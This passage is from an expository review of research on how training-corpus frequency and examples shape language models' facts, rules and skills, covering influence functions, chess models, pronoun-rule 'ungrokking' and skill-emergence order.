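Kandpal's curve, in which accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, measures only the answers that models gave. It can't show whether a model that answered wrongly had never stored the fact or had stored it and failed to recall it. The retraining experiment, in which deleting the documents on rare facts made little difference to the answers, has the same limitation. The model trained on those documents might have stored some of the facts without being able to recall them, but nobody tested for this.

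Smaller models still miss many facts because they have not stored them. Gemma 3 4B failed the encoding test on more than half of the Wikipedia facts, and the probe in *Inside-Out* often failed to rank the right answer first. Many of these failures could occur because the effect of one exposure fades before the next, or because exposures compete for the model's limited capacity. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, a Wikipedia fact's rarity had a small effect on whether the model stored it and a much larger effect on whether the model could recall it. More documents about a fact may help these models partly by presenting it in more contexts, so that more kinds of questions resemble text from training.

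This result may not hold for a fact that appears on a single obscure web page. The model may never have stored it, and in that case thinking is unlikely to help.

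## Rules and skills: when examples in the corpus do not settle what is learned

Researchers can at least try to count the documents that state a fact, such as Dante's birthplace, but a skill may not be stated in any document. A model can learn from obituaries, encyclopedia entries, school exercises and family trees how to work out a painter's age at death, even if none of them explains subtraction. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), ordinary text shapes abilities through cumulative exposure rather than through any single identifiable text.

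A model can learn much of a skill from text in which nobody uses it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on written chess games. A player whose king is in check must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker. Some of the models trained only on games without a single check. When shown the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual reply highest among the legal moves in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models with normal training.

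Training on moves from other positions doesn't teach a chess model that it must respond to a check. One model was given games with checks but was never trained to predict the replies. It gave about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. It had learned which replies were good without learning that it had to choose one of them.

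### Documents that show a procedure

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used them on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model.

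For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found a document in the sample that contained the answer to an intermediate step but ranked below the top 500.

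The documents that ranked highly for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. One set of questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents with a formula or a program for this were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such overlap.

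The reliability of influence functions is uncertain, though. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier work in which influence scores depended more on a text's surface features than on its meaning. A page full of slope formulas might rank highly just because it looks like the answer. Ruis and colleagues tested this with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. But they examined only 2.5 billion tokens of the corpus, and the models got half of the factual questions wrong, so there was no reason to expect the answer to rank near the top every time. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is better supported than any of the percentages.

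### How closely answers follow the corpus

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared tasks by counting instead. They took pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a test question and one from its answer. In a translation task, a pair might be an English phrase and its French equivalent. For a phrase $x$ from the question and a phrase $y$ from the answer, they calculated

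$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{C(x,y)}{C(x)}$$

where $C(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the corpus and $C(x,y)$ is how often the two phrases occur in the same document. If "the house" occurs 10,000 times and shares a document with "la maison" 200 times, the result is 0.02. The researchers then checked whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to the phrases with higher values of $P$.

Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models assign to their outputs with how often related phrases appear in the training corpus. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the two grew with model size and reached more than 0.35. On MMLU, it was weaker and shrank as the models grew. They found no significant correlation for translation or for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. In translation, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appear together in any document of the corpus.

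The arithmetic result means little, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Even for trivia, a rank correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But the difference between trivia and translation fits what Ruis and colleagues found with another method. How often the corpus pairs a question with its answer predicts a model's factual answers to some extent, but predicts its translations much less well.

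### A rule learned and then lost

A model can also learn a rule and then stop applying it, even though the corpus still contains examples of it. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied this in models with 11.5 million parameters. The title refers to grokking, in which a model begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples.

Their main example is the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". The researchers gave the model the words "Sue cried because" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. The name favours "she", but "he" is more common in web text. As a control they used "Tom cried because", where both the name and the general frequency of the pronouns favour "he".

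In one run on web text, the model got 94% of the "Sue" items right by step 925 of 4,400. By step 3,500 it had gone back to preferring the more common pronoun, and it got almost none of the "Sue" items right but still got all the "Tom" items. The researchers had removed nothing from the training text, and the loss curve did not show the change.

They measured this preference as the average of

$$\log p(\text{she}\mid x)-\log p(\text{he}\mid x)$$

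over prompts $x$ with a girl's name. In models trained on the full set of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it ended at +3.68, which makes "she" about 40 times as probable as "he" on a typical prompt. In models trained on web text it ended at −0.52. It fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy, in the two web runs where the researchers considered the measure reliable. Other measurements showed that the web models' last layer carried hardly any information about the name's gender by the end.

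The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories and in none of the nine on web text. This result was the same across three amounts of text and three random seeds. The web runs differed from one another, though. Li and Sreedhar class six as unstable, because accuracy was still changing at the end, and two as never having learned the rule reliably.

They conclude that support frequency, meaning how often the training text contains examples of a rule, determines whether the rule survives. In TinyStories, "she" follows within 16 tokens of a female name or noun about once in every 600 tokens. They have no comparable figure for web text. Their counting program recognized only single-token names, and the web tokenizer splits the girls' names into pieces, so it counted none. A cruder count of adjacent words found 4,547 cases that support the rule and 9,908 that contradict it, a ratio of 0.46.

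So the experiment doesn't give a frequency above which a rule is sure to survive. Li and Sreedhar registered two predictions in advance about how survival would depend on the ratio of supporting to opposing cases, and both failed.

Model size also affects whether a model keeps a rule it has learned. The same test on saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo showed that every model learned the pronoun rule early in training. The smallest Pythia models then lost it, while those with 410 million parameters or more kept it, although all the Pythia models trained on the same corpus.

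### Easy to destroy, hard to restore

The two corpora differ in many ways besides the frequency of "she", so Li and Sreedhar also changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories and trained new models on the edited text. When they changed every case, all three models failed to follow the rule. When they changed 43.7%, which left about as many cases for the rule as against it, none of the models failed completely, but only one clearly followed it.

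They repeated the test with the choice between "a" and "an". TinyStories contains $S=485{,}862$ cases of "an" before a vowel and $C=20{,}731$ cases of "a" in the same position. Changing a share $p$ of the correct cases leaves a ratio of correct to incorrect ones of

$$\frac{(1-p)\,S}{C+pS}$$

The table gives the average accuracy of three models for each version of the text.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct cases per incorrect case | Final accuracy |
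|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on unrelated rules hardly changed. However, each edit turns an example of the rule into a counterexample instead of just removing it. A model that always writes "a" after the last edit has learned its corpus correctly. Li and Sreedhar cite work by Patil and colleagues, who removed the direct evidence for grammatical constructions and found that models still learned them from indirect evidence. Models can apparently learn a rule more easily without direct examples than from a corpus that contradicts it.

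Adding examples did not reverse the collapse, which is why the paper's subtitle refers to "asymmetric control". The researchers supplemented the web text with documents in which girls' names came before "she" and boys' names before "he", and again trained new models, but none recovered the rule. At the highest dose, the added examples were three times as dense as those in TinyStories, and "she" outnumbered "he" by more than 10,000 to 1 for the added girls' names, compared with about 8 to 1 for the tested names in TinyStories.

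Timing didn't explain the failure either. When the researchers put all the added documents before the point in training where models usually lost the rule, one of three models got every test item right while it was training on those documents. It lost the rule again after they ran out.

But the two halves of this comparison used different names. The destructive edits changed sentences about the names that appeared in the test. The added documents used other names, so a model could not pass by memorizing the documents and had to extend the rule to names it had seen in other contexts. Some text could still bring the rule back, since undoing the edits to TinyStories and training again would repeat the original runs, in which the rule survived. The experiment does show that a large number of examples was not enough for this rule in this web corpus, at least for models of this size.

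### Counting a concept's name

It is hard to say what an example of a skill more complex than choosing a pronoun would look like. The easiest thing to count is how often the skill's name appears. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this count predicts which concepts a model has acquired. The concepts were criteria for judging writing and other work, such as "concise wording and clarity".

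To measure how well a model conveys a criterion, Spangher and colleagues had it label texts as meeting the criterion or not. A second model then tried to infer the criterion from the labels and write it down. The first model labelled new texts twice, once with its original instructions and once with the second model's description, and the researchers measured how well the two sets of labels agreed. For "concise wording and clarity", a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needed only the name. To do equally well, one with 8 billion also needed a definition, and one with 3 billion needed a full explanation. The researchers say a model has acquired a concept when the name is enough. "Early" and "late" acquisition here refer to how capable a model has to be, not to a point in training.

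The researchers could estimate this point for 37 criteria. For each, they looked up how often the words in its name, and each pair of neighbouring words, appear in Dolma, an open corpus of mostly web text, and averaged the logarithms of the counts. If exposure to the name drove acquisition, less capable models should be able to acquire criteria with common names, and the correlation between name frequency and this point would be negative. None of the 12 versions of the analysis gave a negative correlation distinguishable from zero, and most of the estimates were slightly positive.

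With only 37 criteria, a moderate correlation could easily be missed, so the researchers ran a broader test on all 1,270, using the capability level at which performance on each criterion rose fastest. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.09, which rules out all but a very weak effect of the kind they were looking for. "Active voice", for example, is made up of very common words, but models had to be fairly capable to handle it well.

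Spangher and colleagues warn that the frequency of a name is a coarse measure, because it mixes ordinary uses of the words with exposure to the concept. A page about a singer's voice adds to the count for "active voice", while an article that uses the active voice throughout adds nothing unless it contains the words. The researchers also used Dolma as a stand-in, because they couldn't search the corpora of the models they tested. The result therefore shows that counting a concept's name is a poor way to measure practice, not that practice is unimportant.

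### Do skills follow frequency?

Skills may still depend on frequency, as facts do. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarizes the quantization model, a theory by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Wang and colleagues found that models with more than 410 million parameters performed better on all four of their tasks when the corpus contained more related phrase pairs. Translation improved too, although the models' word choices in that task did not follow the corpus counts. Ruis and colleagues also cite several studies in which reasoning depended on how often similar problems appeared in the training data.

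These findings are probably right, but they help only someone who already knows which texts count as practice. Wang and colleagues took their phrase pairs from the test questions and answers, so they started with examples of the task. A list of documents doesn't show which skills each one exercises. The chess experiment shows how much might be missed even if someone added that information. The models trained on games without checks had seen no moves that answer a check, yet they ranked the legal answers almost as well as normally trained models did.

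A count can also include text that teaches no general ability, as when the Hubble models memorized test questions and did no better on similar ones. Even for the pronoun rule, which is easy to state, the planned count failed on the web corpus. The quantization model doesn't solve this problem. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that researchers have to identify the separate skills after training, and that the results often don't match any skill a person would recognize.

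Liu and colleagues found another way to predict when skills appear without counting. They tested nine open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks throughout training. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order even when their corpora were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. Tasks that combined two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", mostly came after the separate operations.

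Someone who knows the order in which one model learned these skills can therefore make a good guess about the order in another without seeing its corpus. The order might still reflect frequency, if simple skills come up in similar proportions in most large corpora. It was also consistent only when the researchers used the same accuracy threshold for every model, not when they measured progress relative to each model's best score. And it shows only when a model first passes the threshold, not whether it keeps the skill. The smallest Pythia models also learned the pronoun rule early, but had lost it by the end of training.
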